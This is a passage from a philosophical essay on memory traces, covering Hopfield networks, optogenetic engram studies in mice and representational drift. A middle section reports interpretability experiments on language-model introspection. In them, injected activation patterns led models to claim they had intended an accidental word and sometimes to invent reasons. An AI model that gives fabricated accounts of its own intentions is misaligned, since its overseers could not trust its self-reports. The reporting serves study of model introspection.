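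Righetti and colleagues also use the model to answer Michaelian, who had argued that nobody can say how much of a memory must come from the experience, so perhaps none of it must. They reply that their model gives a definite minimum, but that minimum applies only to these images and this threshold. With a threshold of 90%, the network would have had to keep more. The model also does not refute Michaelian's main claim, because it does not show that a reliable system without such a trace would fail to remember.

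### Is the fragment already about the numeral?

A trace that reliably leads to 36 and not to 39 seems to carry information about which numeral the network saw. In the model, this has to be true. The transformer and the decoder are the same for every numeral, so the output can depend on the image only through the trace. Let *X* be the numeral in the image, *T* the trace and *Y* the numeral that the classifier finally reads. Information theory then guarantees that

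*I*(*X*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *T*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. If the 34 multiples of three are equally likely, it takes log₂ 34 ≈ 5.1 bits to identify one of them. Being right 64% of the time requires at least 2.3 bits, and the trace has to supply them. Even the 10% accuracy with unfilled gaps is well above the 1% that someone would achieve by guessing among 100 numerals.

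Righetti and colleagues concede that one could train a classifier to sort minimal traces directly. They answer that this classifier would have to learn the same regularities as the transformer, so the trace would still depend on general knowledge. But the classifier that sorts complete images also had to learn what digits look like. If minimal traces had no content because a trained network is needed to interpret them, complete images would have no content either.

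Trace minimalists have a better reply: something can carry information without being accurate or inaccurate. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but it is doubtful that they could misrepresent it. Suppose the entries that survive from an image of 36 would fit 39 equally well, and the transformer fills the gaps to make 39. The final image is wrong, but the error arises only when the transformer fills the gaps. The surviving fragment contains no error, since every entry in it came from the original.

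This works for the model because the mask only deletes entries, but connections in a brain can change as well as disappear. Suppose a fault had changed one of the surviving entries, and this was why the network produced 39. If that entry had the function of preserving a feature of the image, it would be like the stuck fuel gauge. On a functional theory of content, the trace would be inaccurate before anything completed it. A minimalist could insist that only the finished memory can be right or wrong, but nothing in the model supports this.

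### Files and props

Andonovski thinks that a trace is linked to one event and also has content about it. He compares traces to mental files, which philosophers use to explain how people think about particular individuals. Suppose a friend tells you that a certain novelist never wears green, and you see a woman in a green blazer without realising that she is that novelist. You have two files on one person, so you can rationally believe both that this woman is wearing green and that the novelist never does. Each file is about her because of how you acquired the information in it, even if some of it is false.

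Andonovski proposes that the index in the hippocampus works like a file and keeps the reference fixed, while a representation spread across the cortex supplies the file's entries. Bea's file on the boat that capsized may contain the false entry "rolled to port". Andonovski can then say that her trace was already inaccurate while she slept, whereas on Werning's view the inaccuracy arose only when she recalled the boat.

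Some of Andonovski's evidence comes from studies of how people search their memories. In a 2023 study, Michelmann and colleagues showed people films and asked questions that made them move in memory from one moment to a later one. The time this took depended more on the number of separate events between the two moments than on the length of that stretch of film. Other studies have found that people tend to retrieve or forget the details of an event together. Memory seems to group details by event, as a set of files would, but an index without content could also do this, so these findings do not decide between Andonovski and Werning. Andonovski also points to experiments in which single experiences quickly left lasting changes in the cortex. These results count against versions of minimalism in which only the hippocampus keeps a lasting change specific to the event.

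Langland-Hassan distinguishes two views of traces. On the first, traces are "monogamous", meaning that each one is a recording of a single event, and remembering replays it. If Lucy replays a recording of her eighth birthday party, she is remembering that party, even if she thinks it was her sixth. On the second, traces are "promiscuous". The brain can use one trace to represent many past events, as well as future or imaginary ones, much as a theatre can use the same kitchen set in many scenes.

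Langland-Hassan favours promiscuous traces, which different events can share. This lets him accept that traces have content, which Werning denies, without needing a separate trace for each event, as Werning does. A stage set can represent a kitchen without settling which evening the play is about. Similarly, if Ann's brain uses the same traces for both of her dinners with Ben, those traces alone cannot make her memory a memory of Monday's dinner. Langland-Hassan therefore treats remembering as a process with several parts, in which the rememberer's intentions, for example, might help to settle which event she is remembering.

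## Whether a trace must be recognised before it can be used

The critics' fourth premise was that Ann can use a trace of Ben's smile only if she recognises it as a record of the smile, just as the host has to identify his tennis balls. Everyone who defends traces rejects this premise, whether or not they think traces have content.

Braude's best reason for the premise concerns how the right trace becomes active. In a lecture printed in Fundação Bial's *Aquém e Além do Cérebro* (2006), he quotes Köhler, who wondered how a present perception makes contact with the right trace among a tremendous number of others. Köhler called this "an astonishing achievement" and supposed that similarity selects the trace. Braude objected that a further mechanism would then have to decide which similarities matter, another would have to apply that decision, and so on. But even a network of four units can select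 a stored pattern by its likeness to a cue, though nothing in the network judges likeness.

### A network that completes a pattern

The physicist John Hopfield described networks of this kind in 1982. Each unit has the value +1 or −1, and every unit has a connection to every other. Suppose the four units stand for answers to four questions about the platform. Was Ben smiling? (Yes.) Was he wearing a hat? (No.) Was he under the clock? (Yes.) Had the train arrived? (No.) With +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", the pattern is

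*x* = (+1, −1, +1, −1).

To store the pattern, we set the weight between units *i* and *j* to *w*ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ, with no unit connected to itself. The weight is +1 if the two units have the same value in the pattern and −1 if they have different values. The network stores only these six weights, not the four values themselves.

Later we give the network the cue *s* = (+1, −1, +1, +1), which is right about everything except the train. Each unit multiplies the other units' values by the weights and adds up the results:

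- Unit 1: (−1)(−1) + (+1)(+1) + (−1)(+1) = +1
- Unit 2: (−1)(+1) + (−1)(+1) + (+1)(+1) = −1
- Unit 3: (+1)(+1) + (−1)(−1) + (−1)(+1) = +1
- Unit 4: (−1)(+1) + (+1)(−1) + (−1)(+1) = −3

Each unit then takes the sign of its total, so the totals (+1, −1, +1, −3) become (+1, −1, +1, −1), which is *x*. The network has corrected the mistake about the train without comparing the cue with a remembered original. The fourth unit changed only because the other three pushed it towards −1.

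In a way, the sums conceal a comparison. For any cue, unit *i* receives the total *m**x*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ, where *m* is the number of units on which the cue and the pattern agree minus the number on which they disagree. Here *m* = 3 − 1 = 2, and the network recovers *x* because *m* is positive. Likeness therefore selects the pattern, as Köhler supposed. But no unit calculates *m*, and the wiring determines which likenesses count, so the network needs no further mechanism to choose the standard of comparison.

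### What the weights leave open

The example also supports the critics on one point. The same weights store the opposite pattern, −*x* = (−1, +1, −1, +1), because (−*x*ᵢ)(−*x*ⱼ) = *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ. If the network had instead learned that Ben stood away from the clock, wearing a hat and not smiling, after the train came in, its six weights would be the same.

The cue therefore helps determine what the network retrieves. Of the 16 possible cues, five lead to *x* and five to −*x*. The other six agree with *x* on exactly two units, and if the units update one at a time, the result depends on which updates first. From (+1, −1, −1, +1), for example, the network reaches *x* if the third unit updates first and −*x* if the first unit does.

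Nobody could tell from the weights alone which platform scene the network had learned. This does not lead to a regress, because whoever supplies the cue need not know what the network has stored. According to the causal theory, the weights are a trace of the scene that shaped them.

### Dividing up the inner observer

Dalla Barba objected that an unconscious process for selecting traces would be a little person who also has to remember. Daniel Dennett had already replied to arguments of this kind in *Brainstorms* (1978). A little person in the head explains nothing if he has all the abilities he is supposed to explain. But a theorist can divide the little person's work among several simpler workers, then divide each of their jobs among simpler workers still, until the jobs are so simple that a machine can do them. A unit in the Hopfield network has one of these jobs, since it only multiplies,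 adds and takes the sign of the result.

Dennett wrote that the simplest workers only have to remember whether to say yes or no when asked. Such a worker "remembers" only in the sense that a bent paper clip stays bent, and the paper clip doesn't have to recognise its own shape to do that. This answers the possible objection that Dennett's description brings memory back in.

The more serious objection is that a system can retrieve a pattern without taking it to be about the past. The network's four numbers could equally describe the platform as it is now or as it might be tomorrow. Tallis argues that a pattern of nerve impulses is only "what it is now", whereas a memory is about something that no longer exists. He adds that an episodic memory is about two things, the smile and the earlier experience of seeing it. Dennett's method can replace the observer who picks out a trace, but anyone who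 uses it still has to say which simple jobs together amount to taking something as past.

### What marks a recollection as past

Retrieval alone cannot mark something as past, because people also retrieve things that are not past. Braude's examples are the time of an upcoming appointment and the fact that whales are mammals. Ann can recall that she is having dinner with Ben on Friday without feeling that the dinner has already happened.

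In *The Analysis of Mind*, Russell suggested that people trust some of their mental images because the images feel familiar. When Ann pictures Ben's face, the mouth may feel more familiar than the eyes, and she will then trust the mouth more. Russell thought people judge their images by this feeling, not by comparing them with a memory that contains no images. If he was right, Ann can trust her image of the mouth without already remembering the mouth in some other way, because the feeling comes with the image. He allowed that there might also be a specific feeling of pastness, and he thought context helps people place events in time, since recent memories usually bring back more of their surroundings.

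Familiarity is a limited guide, though, because it doesn't identify a particular episode. A tune can feel familiar to Ann when she has no idea where she heard it. The feeling also doesn't guarantee that there was an episode. Russell himself imagined that the world had come into existence five minutes ago, with people who "remembered" a wholly unreal past. Their images could feel as familiar as Ann's. Familiarity may explain why she *takes* her image to be of something past, but it cannot make the image a record of a past event.

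Psychologists have since produced this kind of feeling artificially. In 1989, Larry Jacoby and Kevin Whitehouse had people study a list of words and then take a recognition test. Just before some of the test words, the researchers flashed the same word too briefly for people to notice. This made people more likely to say that the word had been on the list, apparently because they took the ease of reading it as a sign that they had seen it before. Judgements about one's own learning can go wrong in a similar way. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites work by Asher Koriat showing that these judgements can depend on cues such as familiarity instead of access to memory traces. If so, people often judge whether they remember something without inspecting a trace, so the regress never starts.

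Some animals also seem to judge their own memories. Robert Hampton reported in 2001 that rhesus monkeys who could decline a memory test did better on the tests they chose to take than on those they had to take. This might mean that a monkey knows when it remembers. Peter Carruthers and others have proposed simpler explanations, in which a monkey can be unsure which picture it saw without having any thought about its own memory. It is hard to choose between these explanations by watching monkeys. In an artificial network, however, researchers can change an internal state directly and find out whether the network uses it, reports it or both.

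### Planting a concept and asking about it

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, tested whether a model could detect a pattern added to its activations. To find a pattern for a word such as "bread", he recorded the model's activations just before it answered the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. He added the pattern while the model was processing this question. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it detected something before naming the concept, and then named it correctly.

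The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the injection strength and layer (stage of processing) that worked best. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models he tested claimed to detect a thought. Injecting concepts also did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. When he injected a concept at a very late layer, the models sometimes mentioned it without reporting an injected thought, so the injected state had affected their output although they had not recognised it.

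Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to memory. He made a model answer a question with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. It usually said the word was an accident. But if he had injected the "bread" pattern into its activations before the word appeared, it was more likely to say it had meant to, and it sometimes invented a reason. Injecting the pattern afterwards did not have this effect. The model's answer about its earlier intention therefore depended partly on a state left over from that moment, and a planted state could mislead it. It had no access to a separate, correct memory to check that state against.

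### Detecting something without knowing what

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model both detected the injected concept and identified it, but a model can detect a concept without identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, two very large models whose weights are public. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one. Qwen detected injections in 53.9% of usable trials at the best layer, but it did not identify the concept more than 13.9% of the time at any layer. When it guessed wrongly, it said "apple" in about three-quarters of cases, whatever concept the researchers had injected.

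They then stopped injecting the concept just before Qwen began its answer. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at a later layer. This suggests that many of the correct answers came from the injected pattern pushing the model towards a word, not from the model identifying what it had detected. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found an even larger gap between detecting and naming in a smaller model. The model reported 61% of concept injections and never reported one when there was none, but it named the right concept in only 3.3% of trials. This rose to 8.7% when the researchers asked only for the first word that came to mind.

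*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) casts doubt on whether small models with public weights detect their own states at all. In the models tested there, injection made "yes" more likely by the same amount whether the question was about injected thoughts or about something plainly false. Qwen3-235B did better in Lederman and Mahowald's tests, but not by a wide margin. At one of the settings that gave the best evidence of detection, it also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

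Singh and colleagues object on different grounds that a model might notice only that something is unusual. They gave models a prompt describing them as obsessed with some topic, but did not alter their activations. Two models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test often called this an injection too. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a third possible answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever its activations became too large, and it would often be right without representing its own states as such.

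General oddness may not be the whole explanation. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), three models were asked which of ten positions in a text had received an injection, and they answered correctly more often than the 10% expected from guessing. They did poorly when the researchers put the concept's name at that position instead of injecting the concept, so the word alone did not reveal the position. But locating an injection does not require knowing what the injected state is about. On the evidence so far, some models can detect that a state is out of place but are much worse at identifying it. This is rather like Ann finding a tune familiar without being able to place it.

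### Using a state without reporting it

Injected concepts are artificial, so it would help to find a state that a model produces and uses by itself but cannot report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's activations that it can put into words. They measured how a small change in the activations *h* at layer *ℓ* affects the activations at the final layer, which determine the model's next word:

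*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final layer, position *t*′) / ∂*h*(layer *ℓ*, position *t*).

The average covers 1,000 texts and every position *t*′ from *t* onwards. From this average, the researchers calculated a direction in activation space for each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. Pushing the activations along that direction tends to make the model more likely to output the word or fragment, now or later. The researchers call the combinations of a few such directions the J-space. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations.

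In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage with line breaks at a regular width. When the model continued the passage, it broke its own lines at about the right place, so it must have been keeping track of their length. Yet no number appeared in the J-space. The researchers then swapped any J-space directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties, and the line breaks stayed where they were.

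When the model was instead asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the J-space and it answered "46". The same swap now changed its answer to "65". When the model was asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed "F" to "S". The same pattern held across eleven passages. The model had used a count to place its line breaks without having that count in a form it could report.

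This doesn't show that a single state does both jobs. The count used for the line breaks was outside the J-space, and the exchange affected only what was inside it. A second experiment comes closer to showing this. When the model read a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared in the J-space whatever the task was. Exchanging it for "French" made the model say that the passage was in French and name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish.

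The researchers defined the J-space by its effect on words, so it is unsurprising that changing it alters what a model reports. A more informative result is that, according to Anthropic, Claude still interacted normally when researchers prevented it from using its J-space, though it lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". These results come from one company studying its own models, and they concern activations rather than lasting traces. But they count against the general claim that a system can use an internal state only after identifying what it represents.

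Even reporting does not require a system to recognise its own state. The answer "46" is about the passage, not the model's activations, just as Ann is talking about Ben, not her neurons, when she says that he smiled. Singh and colleagues make the same point about a model that classifies a film review as favourable or hostile. The model uses its internal states to do this, but nobody thinks it is examining them.

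### The regress about checking

The regress therefore fails as an argument about how traces work and about how a recollection comes to seem past. Nobody has fully explained the latter, and Tallis may be right that familiarity and context are not enough. But the proposed explanations do not require Ann to remember the smile beforehand, so they do not lead to a series of memories that each depend on another.

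One version of the regress does work. Suppose Ann wants to make sure that Ben smiled last Tuesday. She cannot go back and look, and whatever she consults instead raises the same problem. She has to remember or find out the date of a photograph, Ben's answer relies on his memory, and her other memories of the day might be wrong too. She is in the same position as the host with his tennis balls, because she is treating her recollection as evidence and asking where it came from.

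This version shows that Ann cannot check all of her memories without relying on some of them or on other records. But the problem is not specific to traces. She would have just as much trouble proving that Ben had smiled if last Tuesday acted on her directly, as Russell proposed, or if remembering were simply an ability.

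## What experiments on memory cells in animals show

Biologists need experiments, not arguments about regresses, to find out whether brains contain traces of particular experiences. The best-known early search for such traces failed. From the 1920s, the American psychologist Karl Lashley trained rats to run mazes, then cut or removed parts of the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, to find where the memory of the maze lay. The rats' performance depended more on how much cortex he removed than on which part. "In Search of the Engram" (1950) concludes that an engram has no isolated location. Although Lashley joked there that the evidence sometimes made him feel that learning was simply impossible, he did not conclude that rats have no engrams.

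Cutting out brain tissue is a poor way to find a memory trace made of scattered cells, because it also destroys the cells in between. Newer methods identify cells by their activity during learning. In *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed*, researchers tagged the cells that were active while mice learned to fear a box, then reactivated tagged cells in various brain regions while the mice were in a neutral box. They found that a single memory had engram cells in several regions, which helps explain why Lashley could not remove a memory by cutting.

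Experiments of this kind bear on three claims:

1. A specific trace exists, meaning that an experience leaves a lasting change in some cells and not others.
2. The trace causes recall.
3. The trace has content, which can be accurate or inaccurate.

Evidence for the first two would count against Russell and Malcolm, but not against Werning, who accepts both and denies only the third.

### Switching on a fear

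Liu, Ramirez and colleagues, in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, reported the central result in 2012. They used optogenetics, a technique for controlling neurons with light:

1. They altered mice so that recently active neurons would make a light-sensitive protein. A drug in the mice's food blocked this, so taking the drug away opened a period in which active cells became tagged.
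2. During that period, the mice heard a tone and received foot shocks in one box, B.
3. With the drug back in their food, the mice went into another box, A, where they had never received a shock.
4. An optical fibre shone blue light on the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, for three minutes at a time. The light made the tagged cells fire.

Frightened mice freeze, so the researchers measured freezing in box A.

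| Group | Mice | Freezing while the light was on |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging open for two days, light on one side of the brain | 12 | about 15% |
| Tagging open for one day, light on one side | 5 | about 25% |
| Tagging open for two days, light on both sides | 6 | about 35% |
| No shocks in box B | 12 | no increase |
| Tagged cells lacked the light-sensitive protein | 12 | no increase |

Mice that return to a box where they received shocks typically freeze about 60% of the time. The mice that received no shocks had about as many tagged cells as the others, so shining light on just any set of tagged cells does not cause freezing. In another control, the researchers tagged cells while mice were in a third box, C, then gave the mice shocks in box B while the drug blocked further tagging. The mice learned to fear box B, but shining light on the cells tagged in box C did not make them freeze significantly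 more. The groups of cells activated in the two boxes overlapped no more than would be expected by chance.

These results strongly support the first two claims. De Brigard argued that selective forgetting requires some state between an experience and its recall. In these experiments, researchers intervened on such a state and changed the animal's behavior. Andonovski describes the converse experiment, in which Denny and colleagues (2014) silenced tagged cells and stopped mice from expressing a fear they had learned. Liu and colleagues claimed only that their cells were sufficient for recall, since other parts of the hippocampus might support the same memory.

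The evidence for content is weaker. *CREB and neuronal selection for memory trace* suggests that the tagged cells may activate cells in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, and that those cells store the link between the box and the shock. If so, the light would start a causal chain that ends in freezing, and we could describe every step without mentioning content.

The light also made the tagged cells fire together, 20 times a second, whatever order they had fired in during training. The animals still froze, which suggests that the trace doesn't work only by replaying the original order. Cells further along the pathway might restore some of that order, but the light didn't have to supply it for the animals to freeze.

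### Fear of a harmless box

In *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013) tagged the cells that were active while mice explored box A. The next day, they gave the mice shocks in box B while using light to reactivate those cells. When the eight mice returned to box A, they froze in fear much more than before, though they had never received a shock there. They did not fear box C. Eleven other mice had explored both A and C before the shocks, and they too feared A but not C. When the researchers tagged cells in box C instead, the mice feared C and not A.

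This is better evidence that the cells have content, because the choice of cells determined which box the mice feared. During the shocks, the cells apparently stood in for a box that was not there. The result also looks like misrepresentation, since the mice behaved as if box A had been dangerous.

A sceptic can truthfully say that box A now causes fear because the cells it activates became connected with fear, but this leaves out that something has gone wrong. On a functional theory of content, the learning system's function is to connect fear with the places where harm occurred, and here it connected fear with the wrong place. The mistake is in the new connection, since the cells for box A still respond to box A as before.

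The experiment offers less support for structural correspondence. In the dentate gyrus, the cells for A and C overlapped by about 1%. Sets with so little overlap can distinguish two boxes, but they work more like labels than like a map, because the lack of overlap doesn't reflect how alike the boxes are. In CA1, another part of the hippocampus, the overlap was about 30%, and the same procedure produced no false fear. Ramirez and colleagues suggest that CA1 relies more on *when* cells fire and less on *which* cells fire. If so, the relations among firing times might be part of how CA1 represents a box, but this is a guess made to explain a negative result. According to *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed*, later studies found that CA1 engrams respond better to 4 flashes a second than to 20, so the flash rate may partly explain the lack of false fear.

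### Freezing and remembering an episode

A mouse can fear a box without remembering any particular time it was there, just as Descartes's man could weep at a galliard without knowing why. Ramirez and colleagues nevertheless treat fear conditioning as a model of episodic memory. In their 2012 experiment, each mouse had three training sessions in one day, three hours apart, with four shocks in each. If the light made a mouse remember an episode, the experiment doesn't show which session it remembered. A mouse that had learned only that box B was dangerous would freeze in the same way.

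Andonovski shares this doubt, although he thinks engrams work like mental files. He adds that researchers disagree about whether the associations animals learn in conditioning have content.

*A short-term memory trace persists for days in the mouse hippocampus* reports an experiment that tested memory for the location of objects rather than fear. Mice had a brief chance to learn where objects were, and a day later they normally showed no sign of remembering. But when the researchers used light to stimulate the connections of cells tagged during learning, the mice explored an object that had been moved more than one that hadn't. This makes it less likely that stimulating memory cells merely triggers a fear response. Still, knowing where an object used to be is different from remembering the occasion of seeing it there.

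Better evidence would come from behaviour that depends on when something happened as well as on what and where. In 1998, Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson reported an experiment with scrub jays that had learned that worms go bad. The jays looked for worms they had hidden a few hours earlier, but after several days they looked for hidden peanuts instead. A jay might do this by sensing how faded a memory is, without recalling hiding the food. Even so, its choice depends on something about a particular act of hiding food, whereas freezing need not depend on any one shock.

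### Traces that ordinary cues cannot reach

A new memory takes time to stabilise, and the brain normally has to make new proteins for this to happen. Ryan, Roy and colleagues (2015), in *Engram cells retain memory under retrograde amnesia*, gave mice a drug that blocks protein production. The mice could not retrieve the memory afterwards, but shining light on the tagged cells brought it back. Only in mice with normal memories had the engram cells developed stronger synapses and more dendritic spines, the tiny outgrowths on which neurons receive signals.

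*What is memory?*, a review of this work, suggests that the pattern of connections had survived in the other mice. Tagged cells in the dentate gyrus still had preferential connections with tagged cells in the next part of the hippocampus, and shining light on them reactivated similar patterns there and in the amygdala, with or without the drug. The review proposes that this pattern of connections stores the memory, while the strength of the synapses determines whether a cue can retrieve it. *Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia* (Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues, 2017) calls engrams silent when light can activate them for full recall but natural cues cannot.

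Young mice provide a similar case without the drug. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, mice learned to fear a box at 17 days old and later forgot it, as infant mice usually do. At 63 days old, light on the tagged cells made the mice freeze. The light did not have this effect on mice that had visited the box at 17 days old without receiving shocks.

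These results are the best evidence for the first claim, because they separate the trace from the ability to use it. They are a problem for the view that memory is only an ability, since the mice had lost the ability but kept something specific to what they had learned. Bennett and Hacker could reply that what remained was only part of the neural basis of an ability. The experiments cannot refute that reply, because they do not show that the surviving connections have content. On a functional theory, a silent engram might have content, just as a stopped heart still has the function of pumping. To establish structural correspondence, researchers would need to show that the surviving connections mirror relations within the experience, not merely that they link cells that were active together.

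### An implanted memory

Mice can learn to avoid a smell that comes with a shock. In *Memory formation in the absence of experience*, Vetere, Tran and colleagues (2019) replaced both the smell and the shock with stimulation of the brain. They used light on one glomerulus, a small cluster in the brain's smell system where signals from one type of receptor arrive, in place of the smell. They replaced the shock by stimulating nerve fibres leading to the ventral tegmental area, a region involved in reward and aversion. Afterwards, the mice avoided a real smell they had never encountered. If the researchers instead stimulated a different set of fibres that carry reward signals, the mice preferred the smell.

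The effect was specific to that smell and depended on how the two kinds of stimulation were paired during training. Implanted and ordinary memories used overlapping circuits, and the mice needed activity in the same part of the amygdala to express either kind. So the stimulation left a specific trace that later affected behaviour. It is doubtful that this counts as recall, because the mice had no earlier encounter with the smell to recall.

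Suppose one mouse has an implanted trace, another has learned to avoid the smell in the ordinary way, and the relevant parts of their brains are now in the same state. If present function determines content, the two traces have the same content, because both make a mouse treat the smell as a sign of something bad. If causal history determines content, their contents can differ, because the ordinary trace came from a smell and a shock, while the implanted one came from pulses of light and so cannot be about an occasion when the smell and a shock occurred together.

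On a history-based view, the implanted trace can still have some content. The evolutionary history of the mouse's smell system could make activity in that glomerulus represent that smell. On Millikan's theory, the trace might also represent the smell as coming with harm, because systems that learn to avoid things have helped animals when those things did come with harm. The implanted trace would then be false, but it still would not be a memory of any encounter with the smell.

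The mice may also have had an experience after all, although they cannot report one. Light on the glomerulus could have made them smell something that was not there, just before the other stimulation made them feel bad. If so, Werning and Liefke could treat the trace like Leyla's memory of her dream and say that it leads back to an experience of something unreal.

Both views of content predict the same behaviour, so the experiment does not show which is right, but it does make a problem with each clearer. If a trace's content depended only on its present function, nothing would tie even an ordinary trace to Monday's training rather than Tuesday's. On the view that content depends only on the trace's own causes, it is hard to explain what the mouse with the implanted trace gets wrong.

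The result also counts against the critics' fourth premise. The mice had never encountered the smell, so they could not have recognised the implanted trace as a record of an earlier encounter with it, yet the trace worked. Braude and Tallis could reply that these mice remember nothing. That may be true, but they would then have to explain why an ordinary trace must be recognised before it can have the same effect.

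### When the cells change

Engrams also change after learning. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a recent review, describes 2025 work by Ko and colleagues on the new neurons that continue to form in the adult hippocampus. These neurons reorganise the engram's circuits, and precise memories gradually become general. Memories stayed precise when the researchers prevented new neurons from forming, and became general sooner when they promoted their formation. According to the review, Golbabaei and colleagues found a similar loss of specificity, which makes mice that fear one box more likely to fear others.

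Here the trace's history and its present function support different accounts of what it represents, even though no one implanted a memory. The trace came from one box, but other boxes can now set off the same fear. On a history-based view, the trace can still be about the original box and have lost detail. If only present function matters, it is now about boxes of a certain kind. On a structural-correspondence view, the change suggests that the trace has lost some of the relations that distinguished the original box.

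The location of a trace can shift too. Andonovski cites a 2023 study by Refaeli and colleagues in which cells in the cortex became more important for an old fear memory, while one group of hippocampal cells remained essential throughout. Some of the cells involved may not be neurons. *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration* includes groups of astrocytes, a type of support cell, among the cells that form a trace, but describes the evidence for them as preliminary.

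Even in a familiar place, different cells are active on different days, a change known as representational drift. In *Long-term dynamics of CA1 hippocampal place codes* (2013), Yaniv Ziv and colleagues tracked thousands of cells for weeks while mice repeatedly explored the same surroundings. The sets of active cells on any two days overlapped by only about 15–25%. But the cells active on both days kept their preferred places, which was enough to preserve an accurate code for the mouse's position.

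Drift is a problem for the view that a trace is a fixed set of cells, but it need not be for structural correspondence, which depends on relations among patterns. Suppose three places along a corridor activate cells {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {5, 6, 7}. Neighbouring places share one cell and the two ends share none. A month later, the same places activate {11, 12, 13}, {13, 14, 15} and {15, 16, 17}. Every cell has changed, but the overlaps still show which places are neighbours.

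Some recordings fit this description. In *Representational drift in the mouse visual cortex* (2021), Daniel Deitch, Alon Rubin and Ziv analysed the brain activity of mice that watched the same films repeatedly. Individual cells changed their responses, but the relations among the patterns of the whole population remained stable. Two mice have no cells in common, but Rubin and colleagues had already found in 2019 that such relations were similar enough in different mice for them to use one animal's data to decode another's behaviour.

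Stable relations alone don't determine what each pattern represents. In the corridor example, the later patterns would fit just as well if the two ends were swapped, much as the ring of weekdays fits in either direction. A consumer that had learned to respond to cell 1, which fired at the end with the food, would also stop receiving its signal. A few cells that keep their places, like those in Ziv's mice, could settle which end is which, or the consumer could adjust as the cells change. In *The brain in motion*, Mau, Hasselmo and Cai (2020) say they think such changes help animals update their memories.

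The recordings also don't show that the brain uses the relations that persist. A corridor has the same layout every day, so the patterns it produces might keep much of their order even if no later process responded to that order. To apply Artiga's test, researchers would have to disturb those relations and see whether the mice navigated worse. If the relations turned out to drift as much as the individual cells' responses, structure could not preserve a trace's content from one week to the next. Defenders of traces would then have to rely on the causal links between earlier and later patterns.

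## Whether network weights hold traces of what was learned

Researchers can read every weight in an artificial network and retrain a small network with one example left out, but they can't do either with a mouse. It should therefore be easier to find out whether a single training example leaves its own trace in a network than whether a single experience leaves one in a brain. It is still difficult, because many examples change the same weights.

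### Two scenes in the same weights

The four-unit network that corrected a mistake about Ben's train had stored only one scene. Suppose it now stores two. On Tuesday, as before, Ben was smiling under the clock without a hat, and the train had not arrived. On Monday he was smiling too, but he wore a hat and stood away from the clock. Again the train had not arrived. With +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", the patterns are

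*a* = (+1, −1, +1, −1) for Tuesday and *b* = (+1, +1, −1, −1) for Monday.

To store both, we work out the six weights for each scene and add them together.

| Connection | From Tuesday | From Monday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w*₁₂ (smile, hat) | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| *w*₁₃ (smile, clock) | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| *w*₁₄ (smile, train) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| *w*₂₃ (hat, clock) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| *w*₂₄ (hat, train) | +1 | −1 | 0 |
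| *w*₃₄ (clock, train) | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Four of the weights cancel out. One of the other two pushes the first and fourth units towards opposite values, and the other does the same to the second and third.

This is enough to recover both scenes. If we set the first two units to "smiling, no hat" and leave the others at 0, the third unit receives (−2)(−1) = +2 and the fourth receives (−2)(+1) = −2, which completes Tuesday's scene. If we start with "smiling, hat", both units receive −2, which completes Monday's. But the network is now worse at correcting mistakes. If the cue matches Tuesday's scene except for the train, the network recovers the scene only if the fourth unit updates first. If the first unit does, the network settles on −*b*, a scene nobody saw that is the opposite of Monday's in every respect.

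Both scenes contribute to every weight. Half of each −2 comes from Tuesday and half from Monday, so the connection that brings back Tuesday's clock depends equally on Monday, when Ben stood somewhere else. The order of the scenes is lost too, because adding them in either order gives the same totals. And since a pattern and its opposite produce the same weights, replacing *a* with −*a*, *b* with −*b*, or both would have left an identical network.

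### Can a shared trace belong to one event?

Robins uses this kind of storage to argue against the causal theory of memory. The theory distinguishes remembering from relearning by when a person acquired the state behind her present thought. Sven Bernecker and Kourken Michaelian, in versions of the theory from 2010 and 2011, kept this criterion but replaced Martin and Deutscher's structural analogues with traces distributed over a network. Robins argues that the criterion is incompatible with distributed traces.

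In Robins's example, the units of a network stand for features of events, such as "party", "wine" and "restaurant". A woman goes to a birthday party at a restaurant where there is wine, which strengthens the connections among these units. Soon afterwards, thinking of the last party she attended may bring back the rest. Then she drinks wine at a gallery opening and has a work dinner at a restaurant, and both events change the same connections. Even if she later describes the birthday party correctly, the link between "party" and "wine" could have come from any of the parties she has been to. A friend's description of the party would also have blended into the same network. Robins concludes that such traces cannot distinguish remembering from relearning, because no trace has its own causal history to track.

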